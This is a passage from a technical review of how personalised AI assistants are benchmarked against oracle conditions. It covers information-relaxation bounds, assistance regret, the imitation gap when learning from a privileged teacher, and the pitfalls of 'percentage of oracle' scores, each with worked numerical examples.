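The evidence about GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret. Deb and Krishnan fault it for never inspecting a delivery in 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, even though it named those problems. But at the test's prices, inspecting a typical delivery of 20 units would cost $40 and save at most about $29 on average. At the worst defect rate, 6%, the delivery contains an average of 1.2 bad units, and an inspection recovers 70% of them. Each recovered unit saves at most about $35, which is $15 for rework plus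 $20 for a lost sale.

They also found that, depending on the model, stock ran short in 24% to 34% of the weeks when the model had named a real problem. All four models ran short less often in stressed weeks that they hadn't diagnosed, probably because the most severe problems are the easiest to notice and the hardest to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge both limitations and don't rank the models on this measure.

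Failure to notice problems probably doesn't explain the differences in skill, since the detection rates are within four or five points of each other and the skill scores differ by 0.85. The results are much weaker evidence that the models accurately judged how likely those problems were and how long they would last. Deb and Krishnan could test this by putting the reference's exact beliefs in the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did for their negotiators. If skill stayed the same, the differences would come from the models' decisions.

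### A reference that models can beat

In 33 of the 196 runs with a skill score, a model spent less on average than the reference did. Some of these results may be luck, but the reference also isn't guaranteed to have the lowest expected cost. Its beliefs are exact, but it chooses from a short list of options, uses a simplified cost calculation and assumes that a simple ordering rule takes over the following week.

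The models can also buy information that the reference never buys. They can learn the true state of the canal for $30 and that of the cheapest supplier for $25. A model that uses this information well could beat the reference by making better decisions. On one seed, the simple rule cost less than the reference, so Deb and Krishnan left that seed out of the skill scores.

The reference therefore shows that a policy that can't see the hidden state can reach an average skill of 1, but not that 1 is the best attainable. An upper limit has to come from an agent with more information. Deb and Krishnan leave such a clairvoyant bound to future work, and it may be very loose.

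### Charging the oracle for what it knows

Brown, Smith and Sun obtain tighter limits by letting the agent see the hidden information but charging it for using that information. The general name for this method is *information relaxation*. For a single decision, let $r(a,z)$ be the score of action $a$ with a user in state $z$, and $c(a,z)$ the charge. The evaluator may use any charge that averages zero for every policy that can't see $z$. The charge then leaves those policies' expected scores unchanged. The informed agent can still copy any of them, so its best expected score after the charge is at least $J^*$:

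$$J^*\le\sum_z p(z)\max_a\big[r(a,z)-c(a,z)\big].$$

With no penalty, the right-hand side is the state oracle's score. The *ideal penalty* lowers it to exactly $J^*$. For a single decision, the ideal penalty is the action's actual score minus its average score over all users.

In the brief-or-detailed example without the question, a brief answer averages 6.8 and a detailed one 5.2. The ideal penalty is then as follows, where a negative penalty is a bonus for the agent.

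| Answer | User wants | Score | Charge | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Brief | 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Brief | Detailed | 2 | −4.8 | 6.8 |
| Detailed | Brief | 2 | −3.2 | 5.2 |
| Detailed | Detailed | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

An assistant that always answers briefly loses 3.2 with 60% of users and gains 4.8 with the other 40%, which averages to zero. The informed agent gets 6.8 for a brief answer and 5.2 for a detailed one, whatever the user wants. Knowing the preference no longer helps, so the informed agent answers everyone briefly and the bound falls from 10 to 6.8.

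Any other charge that averages zero also gives a valid bound, though it may be looser. If the evaluator halves every charge in the table, the informed agent goes back to matching each user's preference, and the bound is 8.08. If the assistant is allowed to ask its question, the evaluator can calculate the charge from the belief after the reply. The bound is then 8.2, which is again the best attainable score.

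When there are many steps, the ideal penalty at step $t$ is

$$c_t=\big(r_t+J^*_{t+1}\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+J^*_{t+1}\mid h_t\big],$$

where $J^*_{t+1}$ is the best attainable score from the next step onwards. An evaluator who knew that quantity would have no need for a bound. In practice, researchers replace it with an approximation and check how close the resulting bound comes to the score of a real policy.

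Even a crude approximation of the charge for advance knowledge can make the bound much tighter. Brown and Smith calculate lower bounds on cost for a five-period stock-control problem with unknown future demand. In one version, the best attainable expected cost is 607. An agent that knew all future demand would pay only 248, or 41% of that. Adding a charge that cancels only the immediate benefit of knowing each period's demand raises the bound to about 600, or 99%.

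The informed agent's remaining advantages can also suggest improvements to the real policy. In another stock-control problem, with a hidden market state, Brown, Smith and Sun noticed that the informed agent cut its orders just before demand fell. A real shop can't foresee the fall, but it can allow for the possibility. The existing rule didn't allow for it, so they improved the rule to do so.

Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli apply the method to partially observed problems, including a robot that doesn't know its position in a maze. They build their penalties from approximations such as the fast informed bound, and the resulting upper bound is never looser than the approximation used to build it. This narrowed the gap between the upper bound and the score of their best policy by up to 85%. In the maze, the gap was so small that they could argue they had essentially solved the problem. *Hamiltonian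 Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) extends the method to continuous-time systems with occasional observations.

The evaluator needs the simulator's probabilities for these calculations, to ensure that the charge averages zero. *STOCKTAKE* would suit the method, since it publishes all its probabilities. The method is harder to apply when a language model plays the user, because the evaluator would have to estimate how that user might respond after every possible history.

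Measuring how much the observations reveal also gives an upper limit. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (2022) does this for robots, using a version of Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that relates uncertainty to unavoidable errors. The standard inequality is enough for the brief-or-detailed example. The 60–40 split has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A reply that is correct 90% of the time removes 0.51 bits on average. With the remaining 0.46 bits, any assistant must choose the wrong length for at least 9.7% of users, so it can't score more than 9.23, or 8.23 after the penalty for asking. This limit is very close to the true 8.2, and calculating it doesn't require finding the best policy.

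### Regret

In research on learning algorithms, *regret* is the shortfall from a benchmark. High regret is a sign of poor learning only if some learner could have reached the benchmark.

In *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2019) study this question for *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The usual benchmark is a state oracle because it always picks the option with the highest true average. They show that this benchmark and the best attainable score, $J^*$, are the two ends of one family of information-relaxation bounds. The penalty at the usual benchmark offsets the advantage of knowing the chance variation in each future payoff, but not the advantage of knowing the true averages. The ideal penalty offsets both, and the bound equals $J^*$.

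One of the intermediate bounds accounts for how little time the agent has to learn. Knowing the true averages is like having unlimited observations, but an agent with $T$ choices can make at most $T-1$ observations before its last choice. Suppose a user makes two requests and wants the same length each time, and their reaction to the first answer indicates that length correctly 90% of the time. The state oracle scores 20. An agent that had the reaction from the start would score 9.2 on each request, or 18.4 in total. The best a real assistant can do is answer briefly and then follow the reaction, which scores 6.8 + 9.2 = 16. Even this strategy has a regret of 4 against the state oracle.

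When a user forms a new preference for every request, even the best assistant keeps falling further behind the state oracle. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines *assistance regret* for this situation, using a benchmark in which the assistant can't see the preference.

Their assistance game has $T$ rounds. In each, the human acts on the current preference $\theta^{(t)}$, the assistant responds to that action, and both receive the reward $r$. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules for the whole sequence, chosen in hindsight. One rule, $\pi_H$, turns preferences into human actions, and the other, $\pi_A$, turns human actions into responses. Assistance regret is

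$$\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big),$$

where $\pi_H^{(t)}$ and $\pi_A^{(t)}$ are the rules that the two players actually used in round $t$.

Suppose a user wants a summary, a table or a full report equally often, but can signal this only by pressing one of two buttons. The right format scores 1 and any other scores 0. A state oracle scores 1 every time. Two buttons can distinguish only two formats, so the best rules for pressing and responding average 2/3, and a user and assistant who reach 2/3 have no assistance regret.

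In this example, their benchmark is easier to reach than the state oracle. But like Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's oracle value, it assumes that both the human and the assistant play perfectly. If the user presses the same button whatever they want, no assistant can average more than 1/3, but the benchmark is still 2/3. Assistance regret therefore measures how well the human and the assistant learn to work together, and would be an unfair measure of an assistant whose simulated user never changes their behaviour.

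Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show that computational limits can keep an assistant from reaching the benchmark. Their learning algorithms guarantee about 63% of the benchmark's score (a fraction of $1-1/e$), minus a per-round shortfall that becomes negligible as the game goes on. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With the two buttons, the guaranteed score averages 0.42, compared with 0.33 for an assistant that always gives the same format. This guarantee is for the worst case, and a problem this small is easy to solve exactly.

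### Does a user's history determine what they want?

When evaluators can't calculate the best attainable score, they may treat a very high oracle score as evidence that a better assistant could close the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of argument about *reward models*, which judge other language models' responses. Its test has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a rubric listing what that user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response meant to satisfy the rubric and another meant not to. The reward model has to pick the one that satisfies it.

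The best reward model, also Gemini-3-Flash, was right on 72.36% to 75.94% of questions, depending on the subject area, without seeing the rubric or the user's history. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the rubric and a selection of the user's past posts, its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%. They conclude that the reward models err because they cannot infer and apply what each user wants, rather than because the data is noisy or ambiguous.

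The oracle's results do show that the labels are consistent, since someone who knows the rubric can almost always tell which response satisfies it. The test's construction makes this likely, because five annotators checked the responses and Gemini-3-Flash rewrote the unsatisfactory ones until a final reviewer approved them all. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored the responses using the rubrics and agreed with the annotators on 97.5% of the pairs, so the consistency doesn't depend on Gemini-3-Flash judging its own writing.

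The rubric defines the correct answer, so an oracle that reads it doesn't have to infer anything about the user. Suppose two users with the same history ask the same question about a conflict at work, but one wants advice on talking to their supervisor and the other wants to know their legal rights. An oracle with the rubrics gets both right. A reward model that sees only the history has to give the same answer twice, so its best attainable accuracy is 50%, even though the labels are consistent.

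More generally, let $h$ be everything the reward model sees, including the history, the question and the two responses. No model can be right more often than

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max\{P(\text{A is correct}\mid h),\,P(\text{B is correct}\mid h)\}\big],$$

where A and B are the two responses. The oracle's accuracy puts no limit on how close to 50–50 these probabilities are.

The model received no user history, so the 75.94% isn't evidence of poor inference from users' histories either. Some of its success probably comes from the correct responses being better in general. Ma and colleagues note that many personal wishes overlap with what most people would want. Their annotators also rated the correct responses 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others. Even a simple classifier that counted only common words such as "the" and "of" picked the correct type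 of response 61% to 65% of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested whether histories help and found mixed results. Adding raw histories to the prompts of standard reward models lowered their accuracy. When a separate model first used the history to predict the rubric, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without history. They also trained five kinds of personalised reward model. Adding a user profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the larger of two base models, but in only 5 of 15 with the smaller one. Histories therefore seem to contain some useful information, but these results can't show how much, because a better model might extract more.

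A model with the history could ignore it, so the best attainable accuracy in that subject area is at least 75.94%. It could be close to the oracle's 99.09%, or not much higher than what reward models already achieve. Ma and colleagues could narrow this range by asking people to predict the rubrics from users' histories, much as Shin and colleagues had people infer preferences from past browsing sessions. If people did well, that would show that the histories contain information a better model could use. Poor results would be weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a model might notice patterns that people miss.

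## Should an assistant behave as the oracle does?

An assistant usually shouldn't behave as the oracle does, because the oracle has nothing to learn about the user. In the brief-or-detailed example, the oracle never asks which length the user wants, while the best policy for an assistant that doesn't know is to ask every time. An assistant trained to copy the oracle may therefore act just as decisively but be wrong much more often.

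### Proposals that test the user

Zhu and colleagues measured this difference with their simulated design assistant, whose proposals the user accepts or rejects. They call the problem proposal-based sequential assistance (ProSE). A rejected proposal leaves the design unchanged, and only the final design counts towards the score.

The user accepts a proposal with probability

$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,d^2]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

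Here $\Delta V$ is how much more the user values the proposed version than the current one, and $d$ is the number of steps between them. The parameter $\rho$ measures how hard the user finds it to evaluate large changes, and $\kappa$ measures how consistently the user's response follows from the rest of the formula. The assistant can't see $\rho$, $\kappa$ or the user's preferences. If the user rejects a change, they may dislike it, or they may have liked it but found it too large to judge.

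The assistant learns most about $\rho$ from proposals the user will probably reject. This follows from the Fisher information, which measures how much one response reveals about $\rho$ and equals $\kappa^2d^4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of acceptance. Small changes reveal little because anyone can evaluate them easily, and very large ones because everyone rejects them. In an example with $\Delta V=d$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of two steps. The most informative change is about three steps, which the user accepts only 18% of the time, and it provides three times as much information as the two-step change.

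Zhu and colleagues' assistant keeps an exact belief over a grid of possible values for the hidden parameters. It plans two proposals ahead by updating its belief for both possible responses to each proposal and finding the best follow-up in each case. The oracle condition uses the same planner but receives the true parameters. Zhu and colleagues ran every agent with 200 random seeds in each of two tasks.

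### Finding the right branch

In the first task, a corridor of two steps leads to four branches of four steps each, and the user wants to reach the end of one branch. The assistant can propose any position but can make only five proposals. Each step along the corridor is worth 0.75 to the user, each step along the right branch adds 2, and each step along a wrong one subtracts 3. These are the results for users who find large changes hard to evaluate ($\rho=0.3$).

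| Agent | Runs that reach the right end |
|---|---|
| One-step planner | 21.5% |
| Two-step planner | 51.5% |
| Two-step planner that ignores what the first response would reveal | 76.5% |
| Oracle | 99.0% |

The oracle first proposes the nearest position on the correct branch, which the user accepts 69% of the time. It then proposes the end of that branch, which the user accepts 96% of the time. It can repeat a rejected proposal, so it almost always gets the two acceptances it needs. An assistant that copies this opening without knowing which branch is correct picks it only a quarter of the time.

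The two-step planner finishes 47.5 points behind the oracle. Its belief is exact given the user's responses, so the gap can come only from the proposals it uses for learning or from planning badly with what it knows.

The acceptance formula lets us separate the two causes of the gap. Consider a fixed rule that proposes the end of the corridor until the user accepts, and then proposes the end of each branch in turn. The user accepts the end of the corridor 57% of the time and, from there, accepts the right branch 96% of the time. This rule succeeds in about 79% of runs, although it keeps no belief. Working backwards from the last proposal gives a maximum of about 80% for any assistant that doesn't know the branch, even if it knows $\rho$ and $\kappa$. So about 19 points of the gap come from having to find the branch within five proposals, and the other 28 or so come from the planner's short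 look-ahead.

The planner's first proposal was always four steps from the start, halfway along one of the branches. Users accepted 17.5% of these guesses. If only two proposals remained, guessing a branch first would be better than starting in the corridor, with about a 22% chance of success compared with 16%. With five proposals, starting in the corridor is better, with about an 80% chance of success compared with 74%. The planner guesses a branch too early because it looks only two proposals ahead.

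The planner that ignores what the first response would reveal did 25 points better. Zhu and colleagues explain that it still learns from the responses it receives, so anticipating them adds little in this task. That explains why it did no worse, but not why it did so much better. It probably did better because it doesn't expect an acceptance to reveal the branch, so it has less reason to guess one early. Its mistake would partly cancel the effect of the short look-ahead.

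### When a test is worth a proposal

The second task has only two proposals, so a two-step planner can consider everything that might happen. The user values one goal at 5 and the other at 4. An intermediate position, which Zhu and colleagues call a probe, lies on the way to each goal. The probe on the way to the preferred goal is worth 1, and the other probe is worth −3.

| Agent | Probes first | Reaches the preferred goal | Average final value |
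|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step planner that ignores what the first response would reveal | Never | 55.5% | 4.54 |
| Two-step planner | Always | 81.5% | 4.73 |
| Oracle | Never | 99.5% | 4.98 |

The oracle and the least successful agent in the table both propose a goal immediately. This works for the oracle because it knows which goal to propose. The other agent guesses, and the user accepts the wrong goal 88% of the time because it is nearly as good as the preferred one. The preferred goal is then so far away that the user almost never accepts a correction.

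The planner proposes a probe instead. Users accept the right probe 62% of the time and the wrong one only 3% of the time, so an acceptance leaves little doubt about the user's preference. A rejection is less conclusive because 38% of users also reject the right probe, which leads the planner to propose the wrong goal. Under the acceptance formula, the planner should succeed in about 76% of runs on average, which suggests that its result in the 200 test runs was slightly high by chance. No assistant that starts without knowing the user's preference can do better in this task, so the entire gap between the planner and the oracle comes from having to learn that preference.

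Probing made success much more common but raised the final value by only 0.19, because a user who ends up at the wrong goal still gets 4 out of 5. Whether the planner probes depends on how much it would learn. When Zhu and colleagues raised the value of the wrong probe from −3 to −1, users' responses revealed less about their preferences, and the planner proposed a goal immediately.

### What a copy of the oracle learns

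*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce a teacher's actions. Researchers often give the teacher information that the learner won't have, because a fully informed teacher is easier to build. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*.

Let $\pi_S(a\mid h,z)$ be the probability that the oracle takes action $a$ after history $h$ with a user in state $z$. Training typically penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. Weihs and colleagues prove that a learner flexible enough to represent any policy then ends up with

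$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_z p(z\mid h)\,\pi_S(a\mid h,z).$$

The learner takes each action as often as the oracle does on average across users the learner cannot tell apart. In the brief-or-detailed example, it therefore answers at random, briefly 60% of the time and in detail 40%. This matches the user's preference in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases and scores 6.16, which is worse than the 6.8 for always answering briefly. The learner also never asks the question that would raise its score to 8.2, because the oracle never asks it, and more examples of the oracle's behaviour would fix neither problem.

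The loss can be larger when a safe option exists that the oracle doesn't need. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses between four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which is the same in every episode. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every episode. The oracle knows where the 2 is and opens that door. An agent trained to copy the oracle opens one of the three at random and averages −0.67, although an agent that had learned the code could get 1 every time. Further training on rewards might not fix this, since the copy has learned to avoid the first door and would have to enter the right code by chance.

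An agent that copies the oracle can also miss a simple search strategy. In another of their examples, an agent stands in the middle of a line with a goal at one end, and can see only one square ahead. The oracle walks straight to the goal, but its copy moves left or right at random until it sees one of the ends. If each end is ten squares away, this takes 81 moves on average. An agent that kept going in one direction would see an end after nine moves, and could turn round if the goal wasn't there.

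Copying an informed agent can still work when ordinary progress on the task gives the learner the information it needs. This is partly true of Zhu and colleagues' corridor and of the route search studied by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which a robot learns to copy an oracle that knows which segments are blocked. The robot has to check segments to find a route, and each check also gives it information about the obstacles. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the learned policy beat the usual rules for choosing which segment to check. But they explain that copying this oracle amounts to learning the QMDP policy, which doesn't deliberately gather information. They warn that the loss could be large in problems that require a lot of deliberate information gathering.

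In one study, a robot was trained on an oracle's choices in situations that the robot itself had reached. This training helps the robot recover from mistakes that the oracle would never make, but doesn't give it the oracle's information.

Weihs and colleagues' solution, ADVISOR, is to copy the teacher only where the learner could in principle reproduce its actions. A second policy predicts the teacher's action from what the learner can see. The learner mostly copies the teacher where these predictions are accurate and mostly learns from rewards where they are not. An assistant trained this way might copy the oracle's method of editing a document but learn from its own results whether to ask the user a question first. Weihs and colleagues report that ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reward-based learning and standard combinations of the two across 13 tasks.

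A developer can also choose a teacher with less information. In a two-dimensional version of the search for the goal, Weihs and colleagues found that agents learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own.

### A teacher that has to guess

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared an informed teacher with an uncertain one in a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one. The simulated user, one of 624 possible users, then reveals which flight they prefer. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's preferences for these features stay the same throughout. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

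Three small language models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were trained on 6,240 conversations, ten for each of 624 users. One version of each model learned from an oracle that always recommended the flight the user preferred. Another learned from a "Bayesian Assistant". This assistant starts by treating all the users as equally likely, rules out those whose preferences conflict with the choices it has seen, and recommends the best flight for the average of the remaining preferences. It often recommends the wrong flight, especially in the early rounds.

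| Task | Before training | Taught by the oracle | Taught by the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37.0% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| Hotels | 36.7% | 53.4% | 66.1% |
| Online shopping | 54.0% | 61.1% | 72.6% |

These are accuracies after the fifth round, estimated in Qiu and colleagues' statistical analysis, apparently for Gemma. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on the flight task. The same 624 users appear in training and testing, so the flight results alone don't show that the models learned a general skill. The hotel and shopping results are better evidence of that, because the models weren't trained on those tasks. The Bayesian teacher wasn't always better, since Qwen did about equally well with either teacher on the shopping task.

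The imitation gap alone doesn't explain why the oracle was the worse teacher here. By the averaging formula, an ideal copy of the oracle would recommend each flight with the probability that the user prefers it, given the choices so far. Qiu and colleagues had the models always give their most likely answer, so the copy would pick the flight most likely to be right, and no assistant with the same evidence could be more accurate.

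A more plausible explanation is that the oracle's answers are harder to learn from. Suppose that among users who made the same earlier choices, 40% prefer flight A, 35% prefer B and 25% prefer C. The oracle recommends A to some of them and B or C to others, for reasons the learner can't see. In more than a quarter of samples of 100 such conversations, the oracle would recommend B more often than A. The Bayesian Assistant always gives the same recommendation for the same evidence, so the learner can work out the rule from fewer examples.

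Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that wrong answers keep a model from memorising its training examples too closely. To test this, they trained Gemma on an oracle that recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly as often as the Bayesian Assistant was wrong. Gemma did barely better than without training, so wrong answers evidently don't help in themselves. This fits the explanation above, since random mistakes make the teacher's answers even less predictable. The second explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant benefited from starting with the correct probabilities for the 624 users. Teachers that started with incorrect probabilities were somewhat less effective, but Gemma still did far better than before training.

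Qiu and colleagues tentatively attribute the benefit to the Bayesian Assistant's well-reasoned guesses. They found no significant improvement from more training conversations, which counts somewhat against the idea that models trained on the oracle's answers had too few examples. However, they don't report this result separately for each teacher. They could test that explanation more directly by training on the correct probability of each flight, which would remove the randomness from the oracle's answers. They leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason before answering, would benefit as much.

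The Bayesian Assistant remained the better teacher when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with choices made by 500 people. The models it had taught were even more accurate than it was. People's choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, but the Bayesian Assistant assumes that every choice is consistent, so a single careless choice can make it rule out the person's true preferences.

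The experiment doesn't show whether a language model can learn from such a teacher when to ask questions. The prompt told the models not to say they needed more information, and the user revealed the right flight whatever they recommended, so they had nothing to gain by asking. In the brief-or-detailed example, a suitable teacher would ask about length and then follow the reply. Its actions depend only on what the learner can also see, so a learner that copied it perfectly would score the full 8.2.

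## What does a percentage of the oracle's score mean?

A "percentage of the oracle" usually means the share of the oracle's improvement over a generic answer that an assistant achieves. If $G$ is the average score of generic answers, $M$ that of the assistant and $O$ that of the oracle condition, the share is

$$q=100\times\frac{M-G}{O-G}.$$

An assistant that does no better than a generic answer gets 0%, and one that matches the oracle gets 100%. The plain ratio $M/O$ would be misleading on many scales. If ratings run from 1 to 5, with 3 for a generic answer and 4 for the oracle, the generic answer would score 75% as high as the oracle.

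A share of 100% may be impossible to reach. In the brief-or-detailed example, suppose the generic assistant always answers briefly and scores 6.8. The assistant that asks first scores 8.2, the best score possible without the oracle's access. That is 44% of the way from 6.8 to the oracle's 10. If the generic assistant instead always answers in detail and scores 5.2, the share rises to 62.5%, although the assistant that asks still scores 8.2.

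### When asking makes the answer worse

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to test whether language models can discover how a user wants a problem explained. It takes 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and pairs each problem with ten simulated users. For example, a user might want plain language and reassurance, and care more about reassurance. A language model rates the response from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the alignment score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much the user cares about each preference.

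Each model answers in three conditions. In the generic condition it sees only the problem. In the interactive condition it is told to find out the user's preferences first and has up to five turns to do so. The simulated user answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. In the oracle condition the model receives the full list of preferences.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models on the ten benchmarks, and in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), the interactive responses matched users' preferences less well than the generic ones. The shares ranged from −50.4% for o3 on logic problems to 40.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics. Because the 29% counts combinations, it doesn't show how often asking did harm in individual conversations. Nine of the 61 negative shares lie between 0 and −2%, where chance could easily explain the sign. The models are all more than a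 year old, so current ones may do better.

The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to have higher alignment. Li and colleagues conclude that asking too few questions explains many of the failures. But when they made the models ask two, four or eight questions, alignment improved on social reasoning and got worse on mathematics and science, so asking too few questions can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also suggest that models changed parts of the response that were already acceptable.

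The alignment score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. The models solved 65.2% of problems in the generic condition, 61.8% in the oracle condition and 60.1% in the interactive condition. A model could therefore reach 100% of the oracle's alignment score while giving more wrong answers than it did without personalisation.

### A high share without any questions

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher shares on four of PrefDisco's benchmarks. Its method, CAPE (previously called Pep), first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. With a new user, it asks about one preference at a time and updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each reply. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 writes a response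 to suit that profile.

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a language model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the alignment of the final response. They also tested a "population average" that asks nothing and gives GPT-4.1 the average user's preferences. The last column below shows CAPE's share recalculated with the population average in place of the generic answer.

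| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning, 5 questions | Population average, no questions | CAPE, 5 questions | CAPE, measured from the population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 71.4% | 73.2% | 77.4% | 16% |
| Competition mathematics | 76.2% | 74.3% | 80.1% | 23% |
| Social reasoning | 71.3% | 82.1% | 87.3% | 29% |
| Common sense | 55.2% | 72.4% | 78.2% | 21% |

CAPE averages 80.8% of the oracle's improvement, but using the population average, with no information about the individual user, achieves 75.5%. Most of the improvement over a generic answer therefore comes from knowing what users in general want. CAPE's five questions add about five points, or roughly one point each.

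The same problem affects comparisons of how many questions each method needs. The model trained by reinforcement learning needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same alignment in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two subjects, it asked 15 questions and still didn't match CAPE's result after one. But in those two subjects the population average also comfortably beat the trained model at five questions, so much of CAPE's advantage probably comes from the information it has before the first question. How CAPE chooses its questions matters less. In a separate comparison, it closed 24% of the gap with five questions chosen based on the user's earlier replies, and 21% with five random ones.

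### Dividing each model by its own ceiling

Bose and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to write the responses for every method, so all methods on a benchmark share the same generic and oracle scores. Li and colleagues instead divide each model's improvement by that model's own oracle gap. They say this makes models directly comparable, but the AdaptArena results give a reason to doubt this.

The table below applies the formula to the success rates that Shin and colleagues report for their web agents. The agent without a profile is the lower reference, and the agent with past sessions is the assistant under test. The ceiling is the same model with either the relevant preference or the user's full profile.

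| Language model | Points gained from past sessions | Share, with the relevant preference as ceiling | Share, with the full profile as ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.91 | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5.83 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.75 | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.75 | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 2.08 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 3.13 | 9.3% | 17.5% |

Qwen-3-VL-32B completed the fewest tasks of the six models and gained less than half as many points as Gemini-3-Pro. Yet its share ranks second when the ceiling is the relevant preference and first when it is the full profile. It ranks high because it uses the profile poorly. It completed only 25.21% of tasks with the full profile, so the formula divides its small gain by a small number. If its completion rate with the full profile had been five points lower and everything else the same, its share would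 have risen to 24%.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini gained the same number of points, but GPT-5.4 gets the lower share because it is better at acting on a preference it has been given.

An evaluator who wants to rank models can avoid this by using the same two reference scores for all of them. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which covers tests of AI systems that make discoveries, fixes both references when each task is built. The lower one is the score of a trivial policy, such as random guessing, and the upper one is the score of an oracle or the strongest recorded solution. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) also applies the same constants to every method on a benchmark, which preserves the ranking by raw score. For AdaptArena, the lower reference could be the six models' average success rate without a profile, 8.3%, and the upper one could be Gemini-3-Pro's 82.92%.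 Gemini-3-Pro would then get 9.8% and Qwen-3-VL-32B 2.8%.

The references also have to stay the same over time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar formula in which the developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models as their work progressed. This keeps the target current, but it changes the percentage for a model whose score hasn't changed. If the lower reference is 40, a model that scores 60 drops from 50% to 40% when the upper reference rises from 80 to 90.

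Dividing by a model's own ceiling is still useful for comparing two ways of learning about users with the same model. Both methods then have the same denominator, and the share measures how much each method achieves of the benefit this model can get from knowing the hidden user state.

### Small gaps and uncertain references

All three scores in the formula are estimates. If their errors are independent and small compared with the oracle gap, the standard error of the share, written as a fraction, is approximately

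$$\mathrm{SE}(q)\approx\frac{1}{O-G}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(M)^2+q^2\,\mathrm{SE}(O)^2+(1-q)^2\,\mathrm{SE}(G)^2}.$$

The error grows as the oracle gap shrinks. When $q$ is small, the generic answer's score matters almost as much as the assistant's, so measuring the assistant's score precisely helps little if the generic answer's score is only a rough estimate.

With 480 tasks in each condition, this formula gives a 95% interval of about −2% to 36% for Qwen-3-VL-32B's 17.5%, and about 7% to 19% for Gemini-3-Pro's 13.0%. The data therefore can't establish which model has the higher share. Shin and colleagues used the same tasks in every condition, which would probably narrow both intervals, but not enough to be confident of the order.

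A small gap between the oracle's score and a generic answer's also makes an extreme share hard to interpret. Suppose a generic answer has an alignment score of 4.0 and the assistant scores 3.9. The share is −50% if the oracle scores 4.2, but −10% if it scores 5.0. A reader who sees only o3's −50.4% can't tell whether its responses became much worse or the oracle was hardly better than a generic answer.

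If the oracle condition scores below the lower reference, the percentage has the wrong sign. In Shi and colleagues' role-played conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2, the best agent without the partner's persona scored 3.313 and the one with it scored 3.294. If an evaluator used these as the lower reference and the oracle score, an agent that scored 3.25 would get about 330%, despite doing worse than both.

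When the oracle gap is positive, a share above 100% means the assistant outscored the oracle condition. *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't clip shares below 0% or above 100%, so readers can see when this happens.

Evaluators should also average the scores across users before calculating the share. Suppose one user gives the generic answer 2, the assistant 3 and the oracle 4, while another gives them 3.9, 3.5 and 4.0. The two users' shares are 50% and −400%, which average to −175%. The share calculated from the average scores is 29%, because the second user's tiny gap between the oracle's and the generic answer's scores no longer dominates the result.

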